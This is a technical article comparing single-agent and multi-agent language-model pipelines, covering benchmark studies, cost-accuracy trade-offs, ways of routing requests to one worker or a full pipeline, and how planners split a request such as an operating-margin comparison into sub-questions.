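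The crossover remains untested. All three ledger lengths exceed 10 transactions, so no run shows a single agent doing better on a short ledger, which is the part of the theory a developer would use to decide when not to split. The crossover's position is also uncertain, because the estimates range from 6 to 27 transactions and the measured handoff cost is consistent with zero. The error rates behind the predictions came from the same single-agent runs, so only the chain's results really test the model. The researchers also chose their method of analysis after the runs had finished.

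In an earlier pilot with the same model, the effect of longer input depended on what counted as a mistake. The model solved arithmetic problems after as many as 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with no extra text and 6% with the most. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of the longest runs and in none of the shortest, usually with the right number elsewhere in the reply. Pipeline code that looks for that line would reject all of these replies. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might solve the problem without splitting the request, though the pilot didn't test this.

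A test by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen cite, comes closer to the operating-margin pipeline. The task was to calculate results for several investors whose transactions were scattered through long price tables. Experts designed a system with one agent to extract figures and another to calculate for each investor, and code controlled the order. GPT-5 scored 96.5 with this system and 57.0 when it answered several times and the most common answer was used. The cost rose by only 16%. Automatically designed systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. GPT-4o gained almost nothing even from the experts' design (22.6 against 22.1), presumably because it failed too often on the individual parts.

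### The information argument for a single agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem that seems to rule out any benefit from splitting. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that several agents would pass to one another. The agents write M from C, so M can't contain anything about Y that C lacks. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, expresses this as

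I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The same holds for error rates. If some method answers well from M, an agent with C could write M itself and then apply that method. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than that of the system that has only M.

In the operating-margin example, the messages "A: +2.0 points" and "B: +0.5 points" keep all the information needed to answer the question, so by the theorem, the two workers can at best match a single agent.

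The phrase "lowest possible" limits the theorem to an agent that makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't do. Anchan and Sen reply that the argument covers one special case of their model, in which accuracy doesn't depend on context length and every handoff only hurts. The theorem also assumes that both systems start with the same information, but workers can add new information by opening documents the single agent never retrieves. Tran and Kiela exclude tasks with tools from their study.

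The experiments used two sets of questions that require several linked facts, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Every design had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.9% for a system that split the question into ordered steps and 36.9% for one that solved the parts in parallel. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6%, the sequential system 38.7%, and the parallel system 39.9%. Debate between agents came close to the single agent, at 42.0%, and beat it on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 100 tokens, the single agent did worse than most of the alternatives, but the models could hardly reason within that limit.

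On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but not as a stepwise system, and 72 the other way around. In 23 of the 124 cases, the stepwise system had found the correct answer during its reasoning but left it out of the final reply.

Tran and Kiela also tested their assumption by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the stepwise system was clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept a smaller lead throughout. This last result is more relevant to pipelines, which usually suffer from too much text and rarely from garbled text. It suggests that a few irrelevant search results don't justify splitting a request.

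### The 260-configuration study

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and it did include tools. The current version, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5. Each combination had the same tools and prompts and a similar amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

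The study compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and reviews it over up to five rounds. In the independent design, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. The other two are a debate and a hybrid of debate and orchestration. The table gives the percentage change in success rate relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

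| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

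Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, using several agents lowered the success rate by 0.3%. It helped most in Finance Agent, where one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news, and neither needs the other's result. It hurt most in PlanCraft, where a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The centralized system gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately. Its messages used tokens that the single agent spent on reasoning. The operating-margin request resembles the finance tasks, since A's margin doesn't depend on B's.

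Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the text of the execution logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the answers were wrong. Independent agents failed at 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for the single agent and 54% for the centralized system. It is plausible that centralized agents amplify errors less, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it combines the results.

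The study also found that adding agents helps less as a single agent's success rate rises, and stops helping at about 45%. The researchers estimated this threshold by fitting an equation to all 260 results. The rule held for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

The threshold is not firm. When the researchers allowed for the similarity of results within a benchmark, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). Two results also don't fit it. Debate gained 5.6% on Workbench, although the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the centralized design lost on Terminal-Bench, although the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Developers can still learn a lot by running one agent on a sample of real requests before building anything more, because splitting has little left to improve if that agent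 answers most of them correctly.

### Why 87% and 0.373 can both be right

The same equation picked the best design for 87% of the configurations left out when fitting it. Yet its R² on such configurations was only 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates. An equation can pick the best design even when it predicts success rates poorly. Suppose it predicts 50% for a single agent and 60% for a centralized system, and the true rates are 30% and 45%. Both predictions are far too high, but the equation still correctly picks the centralized system.

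Ranking was also easier than it would be for a new kind of task, because the configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. The number of tools, one of the equation's inputs, differs for every benchmark, so it identifies the benchmark. An equation that captured only which design usually wins on each benchmark would probably do well on this test. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and an equation based on the models' general capability was right 54%.

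The equation did worse when tested on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web-research benchmark. It predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid's actual success rate was between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or debating system did best with each model. The 87% therefore describes how regular the results were within the tested benchmarks, not the chance that the equation would identify the best design for a new pipeline.

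### Smaller gains from stronger models

If splitting mostly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its value should fall as models improve. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (May 2025), Gao, Li and colleagues found such a decline when they reran older multi-agent systems with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared the results with those in the systems' original papers, which used ChatGPT.

| Task | ChatGPT: one agent → several | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one agent → several |
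|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% |

Part of the decline is inevitable, since a model that scores 94% has little room to improve. But the share of errors removed also fell, from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 33% to 6% on MBPP. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, using several agents still raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 25.0% to 38.3%. The newer models in the study by Kim and colleagues also improved on tasks where their scores were low. On web research, Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% alone to 50% with the best multi-agent design, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%.

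Across nine datasets, the multi-agent systems read 1.2 to 220 times as many tokens as a single agent and wrote 2.1 to 21.6 times as many. The largest increase in reading came from debates about AIME problems, in which the agents repeatedly reread one another's solutions. The smallest came from checking claims against retrieved documents, where the documents make up most of the text whether there is one agent or several. A pipeline that reads company reports should be nearer the low end if each report goes to only one worker.

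To explain why several agents often failed to help, Gao and colleagues treat a system as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as edges. They describe three kinds of defect:

- **Node-level:** the agent with the hardest part limits the whole system. On about 80% of the examples, the single agent and the multi-agent system were either both right or both wrong. If a model can't find operating income in B's report, a separate worker for B won't change that.
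- **Edge-level:** an agent receives more than it can handle. In one programming task, other agents listed so many unlikely special cases that the agent writing the code got the main task wrong. A final-answer stage that receives long drafts runs the same risk.
- **Path-level:** information disappears on the way. In a mathematics debate, one agent reached the correct answer, 55. The summary reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the agent changed its answer to 28.

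The researchers found the last two by reading individual cases, so the study doesn't establish how common they are. Their remedy was to try a single agent first and pass the request to several only if its answer failed a check.

### One agent in several roles

A developer may want the planning, extraction and review that a multi-agent system provides without the cost of separate agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), Jiawei Xu and colleagues prove that one agent can reproduce such a system exactly under certain conditions. The agent keeps a single conversation, and the code adds the next role's instructions before each step.

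All the agents must use the same model, and it must generate text without randomness or with the same random numbers. The tools must always return the same result for the same input, and the choice of the next role must depend only on the visible history and tool results. Each step then gives the model the same instructions and history as before, so the outputs match at every step.

The proof also assumes that every agent receives the whole shared history. The two operating-margin workers don't, because A's worker never receives B's report. One agent could imitate them only if the code cleared its context after the first company and before the second. The theorem therefore shows that separate roles don't need separate agents, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a short context.

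In tests with GPT-4o mini, a single agent came close to the original systems on most benchmarks. The largest loss was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, where the score for a workflow from the generator AFlow fell from 72.1 to 68.4. The estimated cost of that test fell from $1.44 to $0.53 because the model's cache lets it reuse calculations for text it has already processed. The researchers estimated this saving because they couldn't control the cache of a commercial model. On Qwen-3 8B, where they could measure the saving, the single agent was hardly any faster with AFlow's workflow (53.5 seconds against 55.0) and slightly slower with one from their own generator (4.8 against 4.3).

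Different models can't share a cache, so the saving disappears in a pipeline that uses a cheap model for extraction and a stronger one for the final answer. The proof doesn't cover such a pipeline either.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) lets the model choose the role. Each former agent becomes a skill, with a short description and instructions for doing the job, and the model picks skills from a library by their descriptions. On three benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, this replaced three or four model calls with one and cut tokens by 54% and waiting time by 50% on average. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both designs scored 100% on programming, but this means little because the test checked only for valid syntax.

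Li's conditions for a faithful conversion are that the agents can work one after another, share all their history and use the same model. A router with workers and a final-answer stage can meet these conditions, but systems that rely on independent attempts, private information or opposing sides in a debate can't.

The library also has a size limit. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose skills accurately up to a certain number, then became much less accurate. Similar descriptions caused many of the errors, so "extract operating income" and "extract operating profit" would be a bad pair to include. It helped to group the skills so that the model chose a category first and then a skill within it. An agent with only search, extraction and calculation skills is unlikely to have this problem, but one with a separate skill for every company's report format might.

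## Routing a request to one worker or to the full pipeline

Most services receive some requests that benefit from splitting and others that don't. One worker can answer a question about A's 2025 revenue, but the operating-margin comparison needs the full pipeline. The router has to distinguish between them before any tool has run, usually from the user's words alone.

Sending the revenue question through the pipeline wastes time and adds steps that can fail. If the margin comparison goes to one worker, that worker may have only A's reports and answer anyway. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OrchestraBench*, a benchmark of how multi-agent systems fail, that misrouting is often silent because the user still gets a plausible reply.

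### What a wrong route costs

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 700 are single and 300 compound. The success rates below are invented.

| | Sent to one worker | Sent through the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 700 single requests | 95% | 90% |
| 300 compound requests | 30% | 80% |

With no router and every request going through the pipeline, 700 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.80 = 870 requests succeed. A perfect router would raise this to 700 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.80 = 905, so routing can add at most 35 successes. For a router that is right with probability a on both kinds of request, the number of successes is

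S(a) = 700[0.95a + 0.90(1 − a)] + 300[0.80a + 0.30(1 − a)] = 720 + 185a.

A router that is 90% accurate gets 886.5 successes. S(a) equals 870 when a is 150/185, or about 81%, and a less accurate router does worse than no router. This threshold rises to 91% if half the requests are compound and falls to 53% if one in ten is.

Sending a compound request to one worker is also the worse mistake. It lowers the success rate by 50 points, whereas sending a single request through the pipeline lowers it by 5. Suppose two routers each handle 1,000 requests and misroute 100, so both are 90% accurate. If the first router's mistakes are all single requests sent through the pipeline, 900 requests succeed. If the second's are all compound requests sent to one worker, only 855 succeed, which is worse than having no router.

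For this reason, doubtful cases should go to the pipeline. If p is the probability that a request is compound, sending it to one worker has an expected gain of 0.05(1 − p) and an expected loss of 0.50p, so one worker is the better choice only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. A request with a 20% chance of being compound is probably single, but it should still go through the pipeline. Suppose a router follows this rule and handles 98% of compound requests correctly but only 80% of single ones. Its overall accuracy falls to 85.4%, but it gets 895 successes, more than the router that was 90% accurate on both.

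The calculation so far leaves out the cost of running the pipeline. The 90% accurate router avoids 660 of the 1,000 pipeline runs, so even a router below the 81% threshold may be worth having if the pipeline is expensive. If the extra cost of a pipeline run equals 5% of the value of a correct answer, the limit on p rises from 9% to 18%.

### Keyword rules

The simplest router is a list of rules in code. It might count the companies and years in a request, look for words such as "compare" or "versus", and read any labels that the application has attached. If the request names two companies, the code starts the pipeline. Such rules take almost no compute, and a developer can see exactly why the router sent a request to one worker or to the pipeline.

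Rules fail when a request's wording doesn't match the task. "Which of our suppliers improved its margin more?" contains no company name and neither keyword. A rule that treats "and" as a sign of two tasks would split a question about Marks and Spencer.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when such signals mislead a router that must choose between calling a tool, running code, splitting the task and reasoning without tools. They wrote the correct choice for each of 26 cases. Surface flags matched the task in 16 cases. In the other ten, the flags were missing or misleading, but the written description made the task clear.

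| Router | 16 matching cases | 10 misleading cases | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route every time | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Rules based on flags | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Word frequencies | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The word-frequency router compares the description with a fixed sample text for each route and gives rare words more weight. It uses no language model and needs no training, yet it routed every misleading case correctly. Reading the description evidently mattered more here than having a powerful model.

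Twenty-six cases can't show much beyond that. The rules scored zero on the ten misleading cases largely because those cases were chosen to defeat the flags. How much this matters to a service depends on how often its own flags mislead. If 2% of its requests had misleading flags and the rules performed as they did here on each kind of request, they would be right 98% of the time. The language model's perfect score doesn't establish near-perfect accuracy either, since a router with a true accuracy of about 87% could plausibly get all 26 cases right. The model repeated its score in three passes over the same cases, which shows only that its choices are stable. The paper describes the experiment as a test of the mechanism and leaves a graded comparison to larger sets of tasks.

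### Trained classifiers and their labels

A trained classifier is a small model that scores each path for a given request. It learns from past requests labelled with the right path. People can write these labels, or the developer can run every path on each past request and record the cheapest one that succeeded.

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of the automatic method. Its system answered each question from the model's memory, after one document search, or after several rounds of searching and reasoning. These methods took an average of 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question, respectively. The researchers ran all three on sample questions and labelled each question with the simplest method that got it right. When all three failed, they labelled the question "one search" if it came from a dataset built around single documents, and "several rounds" if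 it came from a dataset that requires several linked facts.

The classifier chose the labelled path for only 54.5% of questions. It sent 31% of the questions that needed several rounds of search to a single search, which is the more harmful kind of mistake. The table shows the effect with FLAN-T5-XL, a small Google model. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

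| Method | F1 | Time (one search = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always one search | 44.3 | 1.0 |
| Trained router | 46.9 | 3.6 |
| Always several rounds | 48.9 | 8.8 |
| Perfect router | 56.3 | 2.1 |

The router scored two points lower than always taking the longest path but took less than half the time. Even a poor classifier can therefore be useful for saving time. The perfect router beat the longest path, which shows that extra searching made the model get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. No real router could match the perfect router's score, because that requires knowing which method worked.

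Labels made this way must also cover the questions that every path gets wrong. When Jeong and colleagues left out the labels based on a question's origin, the classifier's measured accuracy rose to 60.3%, but the system's answers got worse. The training data then had no examples of the hardest questions, many of which needed the longest path.

Second, labels go out of date when the answering model changes. FLAN-T5-XL had an F1 of 21.1 from memory alone and 44.3 with one search, while GPT-3.5 scored 48.6 and 47.0. Labels made with the weaker model would send GPT-3.5 to search on many questions it could answer from memory. Upgrading a pipeline's model therefore means rerunning the paths to make new labels and retraining the classifier. The classifier can stay small, since a version with 60 million parameters was only a point less accurate than one with 770 million.

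### How often a trained router goes wrong

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger counts of routing mistakes. Its router chooses which of eight language models should write a tool call, not between one worker and a pipeline, so its error rates don't apply directly here. But it works in the same way and has a careful method for handling doubt.

A classifier with 67 million parameters reads the user's latest message, the names of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits. It scores each model, and a further step calibrates the scores so that a model scoring 0.9 should be right about nine times in ten. The router then picks the cheapest model that scores at least 0.9. If none does, it picks the highest-scoring one. If it estimates at least a 75% chance that every model will fail, it returns the request to the agent, which can ask the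 user for clarification or try the most expensive model anyway.

The routing decision takes under 17 milliseconds in 99% of cases. To make the labels, the researchers ran about 99,000 requests on all eight models, which cost about $2,300. The router got 78.3% of test requests right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. Much of this result came from how the router used the classifier's scores. With raw scores and a cutoff of 0.5, the same classifier got only 73.3% right, though at less than half the cost.

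On 9,746 test requests, the router made the wrong decision 1,325 times, or 13.6%. In 640 cases it picked a model that failed although another would have succeeded, and in 85 it declined a request that some model could answer. In the remaining 600, it picked a model when none could answer and it should have declined. Those 600 errors wasted money but lost no correct answers, so a better choice would have helped the user on 7.4% of requests.

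The router made more mistakes on more complicated requests. Its error rate rose from 11.9% with one available tool to 16.3% with 11 to 50. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that long lists of tools may not fit into the classifier's input. However, most requests with that many tools came from a single dataset of difficult conversations, so the number of tools may not be the cause. The error rate rose more with the length of the text, from 7.4% for requests with fewer than 15 words to 25.7% for those with 108 or more. A pipeline's router may face a similar problem, since compound requests are often longer.

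The router also failed to recognise most doubtful cases among unfamiliar requests. On test data similar to its training data, it declined 57% of the requests that no model could answer, but on a separate benchmark it declined only 2.8%. A fallback depends on the classifier recognising doubtful cases, so a developer should recalibrate the classifier on labelled requests from the service where it will run.

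### A language model as the router

A language model can route requests without training examples. The developer writes a prompt that describes each path and includes the user's request, often with the recent conversation. A schema restricts the reply to a few permitted values, such as "one worker", "pipeline" and "unsure". The code reads the value and starts the matching path, or the pipeline if the value is "unsure". As with tool calls, the model can still choose a permitted value that is wrong.

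*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the router behind the AWS mode that sends simple requests straight to one specialist. The router is a fast classifier, in this case the small model Claude 3 Haiku. If the classification is uncertain, the message goes to the supervisor, the model that plans the work and delegates it. The supervisor's memory also includes exchanges that bypassed the supervisor, so the context is available if the user's next message needs several specialists.

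The researchers labelled about 100 routing decisions each for a travel assistant and a mortgage assistant. The classifier was right 90% of the time on travel and 92% on mortgages, and took about 350 milliseconds per decision. With the bypass, the top-level agent added 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to each turn. Under full orchestration, the supervisor spent more than 13 seconds per turn on messages to other agents.

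In the invented example, 90% accuracy would be enough to make routing worthwhile. But with only 100 labels, a measured 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%, barely above the threshold. The type of mistake also matters, and the paper reports this only in part. At most 3% of decisions moved a conversation to the wrong specialist. Many of the other mistakes may have been unnecessary trips to the supervisor, which would be less serious, but the published figures don't count these separately.

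A language model can also score each request's difficulty, and the developer can choose how high the score must be before a request goes to the full pipeline. Gao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score mathematics problems, then sent those above a threshold to several agents and the rest to one. Compared with using several agents every time, this halved the cost and raised accuracy by 2%. The test mixed school problems with AIME competition problems, so the easy and difficult cases were unusually far apart and simpler to sort than the requests most services receive.

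The routing model has to be capable enough to tell different kinds of request apart. *RDL-Bench* (Cheng and Luo, 2026) tested routers on questions about existing data and questions about the future. "Which cities had the most customers?" needs a database query, while "Is this seller likely to get low ratings next month?" needs a prediction program. Large models routed these questions reliably, but small ones favored one kind of answer so consistently that the whole system did worse than a random baseline. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model could find the relevant tables but couldn't classify the question. A developer who chooses a small model for speed should therefore check its accuracy on each kind of request separately, because overall accuracy can hide such a bias.

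### Trying the cheap path first

A cascade postpones the decision. It sends every request to one worker, checks the answer, and starts the full pipeline only if the answer fails. The router then has an actual result to judge and doesn't have to guess from the wording. Gao and colleagues write the expected cost per request as

C<sub>cascade</sub> = C<sub>one</sub> + (1 − q)C<sub>several</sub>,

where C<sub>one</sub> is the cost of a single agent, C<sub>several</sub> the cost of the multi-agent system, and q the share of requests that stop after the first attempt. Relative to using several agents every time, the saving is q − C<sub>one</sub>/C<sub>several</sub>. It is large when the single agent is both cheap and usually right.

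The paper reports a saving of up to 20% in its abstract and up to 88.1% in its introduction. The detailed results, which measure the saving in tokens, explain both figures.

| Task | Single agent correct | Tokens: several agents | Tokens: cascade | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 8,837 | 1,056 | 88% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 2,101 | 722 | 66% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 81,159 | 64,879 | 20% |
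| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 22.3% | 3,144 | 3,046 | 3% |

The 88% saving comes from school mathematics, where the single agent solved nearly everything, and the 20% saving comes from AIME. Neither figure is typical, and "up to 20%" understates the maximum. A developer can expect a saving close to the single agent's success rate, minus the cost of the first attempt.

Even that is optimistic. The token counts in the table match the formula almost exactly if q is the single agent's accuracy, which implies a check that catches every wrong answer, accepts every right one and uses no tokens. Such a check also explains why the cascade often beat both systems on accuracy. A request gets two attempts, and the cascade keeps the first answer whenever it is right. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the cascade scored 32.4%, against 22.3% for one agent and 23.0% for several.

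Programs with tests come close to this ideal. Questions about company accounts don't, because code can check that an answer gives a margin change for both A and B but can't easily check that the figures came from the right reports.

In the invented example, one worker alone succeeds on 755 requests and fails on 245. If the check catches all 245 failures and the pipeline then succeeds at its usual rates, the cascade reaches 954.5 successes. If the check catches only half of them, the cascade reaches about 855, fewer than the 870 from using the pipeline every time. To match 870, the check has to catch at least 58% of the failures. The real threshold is probably higher, since requests that one worker fails on are likely to be harder for the pipeline too, and a real check will also reject some correct answers.

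In a cascade, users whose requests are escalated must wait for both attempts. A cascade is also unsafe if the first worker can place an order or send an email, because the second attempt may repeat the action.

### Choosing several workers at once

Some routers have to choose more than one worker. In the AWS design, the supervisor has a tool called send_message, which takes a recipient and some text. The supervisor can call it several times at once, so independent specialists work in parallel while it waits for their replies. For the operating-margin request, it would have to message both the worker for A's reports and the worker for B's, because the pipeline can't answer without both.

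The more workers a request needs, the more likely the router is to miss one. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each required worker, it finds all of them 64% of the time when the request needs two and 33% of the time when it needs five.

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tested this kind of choice with databases. Each of its 815 tasks came with a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases and needed about three of them on average. The best router was an agent that searched the catalogue, inspected databases and revised its selection over up to 30 turns. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it chose exactly the right set for 60.55% of tasks, the highest score in the study. No system scored above 34.66% when the router also had to identify the type of task and any order in which the databases depended on one another.

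This agent missed 20% to 33% of the databases a task required, depending on the model. Routers that inspected at most three databases and then decided in one step missed 52% to 70%. Those figures count an invalid reply as missing every required database, and with the weakest models almost half of the one-step replies were invalid. The gap is therefore partly due to formatting and partly to the limit of three inspections.

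Luo and colleagues also measured how much a single search of the catalogue could find, counting the ten best results.

| Databases required | Share of them found | Tasks with all of them found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 2–3 | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| 4–5 | 79.8% | 40.8% |
| 6–8 | 61.5% | 3.9% |

A search that works for tasks with two databases may not work for tasks with five, which a developer could miss by looking only at the middle column. A router that can search again does better, which is one reason to give it more than one step when requests may need many workers.

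Sometimes no router could choose correctly because the request is ambiguous. In 105 of the tasks, the wording fitted two databases. For example, "How many courses are offered by the department?" could refer to the physics department or the computing department, which had separate databases. A router that doesn't ask can be right about at most one of the two meanings, so its average score can't exceed 50%, and the tested systems scored between 18% and 20%. When they could ask the user one question, they scored between 58% and 61%. The user was a simulation that answered only questions about the ambiguous point, so real conversations may go less smoothly. Still, a router for company accounts should probably be able to ask the user which company or year they mean, as well as choose "one worker", "pipeline" or "unsure".

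## Splitting a request into sub-questions

Once the router sends a request to the full pipeline, a model called the planner writes the sub-questions and lists which of the others must be answered before each one. Code then reads this plan and starts the workers. A worker often receives only its own part of the plan, so it can rarely detect that the plan is wrong.

### Parallel parts, chains and graphs

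Small changes to the operating-margin request produce the three forms a plan can take.

| Request | Planned sub-questions | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Parallel:** Which company raised its operating margin more from 2024 to 2025, A or B? | 1. By how many percentage points did A's operating margin change from 2024 to 2025? | – |
| | 2. By how many percentage points did B's operating margin change from 2024 to 2025? | – |
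| **Chain:** How did the operating margin of A's largest competitor change from 2024 to 2025? | 1. Which company was A's largest competitor in 2025? | – |
| | 2. By how many percentage points did that company's operating margin change from 2024 to 2025? | 1 |
| **Graph:** Which company raised its operating margin more from 2024 to 2025, A or B, and what reason did it give? | 1 and 2. As in the parallel plan | – |
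| | 3. What reason did the company with the larger gain give for it in its 2025 annual report? | 1, 2 |

In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), the model writes its plan in JSON, a text format that code can read. The last part of the graph would look like this:

```
{"id": "Subtask 3",
 "description": "What reason did the company with the larger gain
                 give for it in its 2025 annual report?",
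 "dependencies": ["Subtask 1", "Subtask 2"]}
```

The code immediately starts every part that has no dependencies, and starts each of the others when the answers it needs arrive. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HybridFlow*, describe a system that shares the parts between a small model on the user's device and a larger one in the cloud. They measure how much of a plan can overlap as

(n − L)/n,

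where n is the number of parts and L the number on the longest chain of dependencies. The result is 1/2 for the parallel plan, 0 for the chain and 1/3 for the graph. If all parts took equally long, this would be the share of time saved. In practice the saving can disappear. When Dong and colleagues trained a small planner on good plans, the measure rose from 10.7% to 34.3%, but the average time per question also rose, from 10.8 to 11.6 seconds.

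Some systems revise the plan as they go, which brings the pipeline closer to a planning agent. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes a first chain of sub-questions and answers them from memory. After each search, another agent corrects an existing entry or adds a new one.

### Choosing between a chain and parallel parts

When a planner is unsure whether the parts of a request depend on each other, running them in a chain is safer than running them in parallel. Chaining independent parts wastes time but can still produce the right answer, whereas running dependent parts in parallel sends out a question such as "How did that company's margin change?" before an earlier step has identified the company.

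*JADE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner choose whether and how to split a question. The system answers questions using Wikipedia, with one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acting as both planner and workers. The planner has a serial tool for sub-questions that depend on earlier ones and a parallel tool for sub-questions that a search can answer independently. The published prompt names both tools for dependent questions, apparently by mistake, so the planner has to rely on the tools' descriptions to choose between them. Each tool may write at most four sub-questions, which must not overlap, and the serial tool must write as few as possible. When the planner splits a question, it may not add any other step in that round. Each sub-question then goes back to the planner, which can have it answered or split it again.

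The planner split one test question, about the heritage of the actor who first performed "Something's Gotta Give", into sub-questions to be answered in order. The first was who the actor was, and a search found Fred Astaire. The second was about "the heritage of this actor", which another step rewrote as "Heritage of Fred Astaire" before searching. In a chain like this, either a step has to add the earlier answer to the next question, or the worker has to receive that answer along with its question.

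During training, the planner received a reward for correct final answers, and the researchers could subtract a penalty for extra rounds and searches. On questions that need several linked facts, the planner tried parallel splits at first but came to prefer serial ones. On simple factual questions, it mostly stopped splitting. The paper attributes the shift to serial splits to dependencies between the sub-questions, which is plausible. But its pseudocode handles sub-questions one at a time either way, so parallel splits got no reward for speed. The preference for serial splits might be weaker in a system that ran independent sub-questions at the same time.

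*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a formula to score a request from 0 to 10 by its length, its number of requirements, the subjects and tools it involves, and the reasoning it seems to need. One agent handles any request that scores below 7. At 7 or above, the system splits the request into parallel parts, or into a chain if the parts depend on one another. Scores above 8.5 allow a graph, and scores above 9 allow a manager with specialised workers. The operating-margin request has only 14 words, one question and one "or", so it would need near-maximum scores on everything else to reach 7 and would probably go to one agent.

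### What a good split must satisfy

*Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for splitting a request. Each part must be one that some worker can answer, the parts together must cover the whole request, and the parts must not overlap. If some parts depend on others, the plan must also list every dependency and contain no circular ones.

| Condition | A bad split of the margin request or its variants | What goes wrong |
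|---|---|---|
| Covers the request | The only sub-question is about A | The final-answer stage has nothing to compare A with |
| No overlap | One part asks for A's margins in 2024 and 2025, another for the change between them | Two workers do the same job and may return conflicting figures |
| Some worker can answer each part | "How did the margins of A and B change?" goes to a worker that has only A's reports | The worker answers half the question or guesses |
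| States dependencies | "What reason did that company give?" has no dependencies | The worker starts before anyone knows which company it is |
| No cycles | Part 1 looks for the report of the company named in part 2, and part 2 takes the company's name from the report in part 1 | Neither part can start |

Whether a worker can answer a part depends on the worker as well as the wording. Li and colleagues give the example of a request asking how much tin must be mixed with copper to lower the melting point to 800 °C. A planner might write "Determine the melting point of tin and copper" as one step. Their search agent may not answer this properly because it covers two metals, so the planner should write a separate question for each. With the same trained planner, JADE's average score on two sets of questions was 41.1 with untrained workers, 56.8 with GPT-4o as the workers and 58.2 with small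 workers trained alongside the planner.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, reports a case where an agent missed a dependency. The agent assigned a testing job before creating the branch, a separate line of the code, that the job needed. The job failed, and the agent didn't assign it again after creating the branch.

### Details lost or added

A plan can cover both companies and still omit a constraint. Suppose the planner writes "How did A's operating margin change?" and leaves out the years. The worker might find a newer quarterly report and compare two quarters of 2026. Its answer would be a plausible number of percentage points, so the final-answer stage would have no sign of an error.

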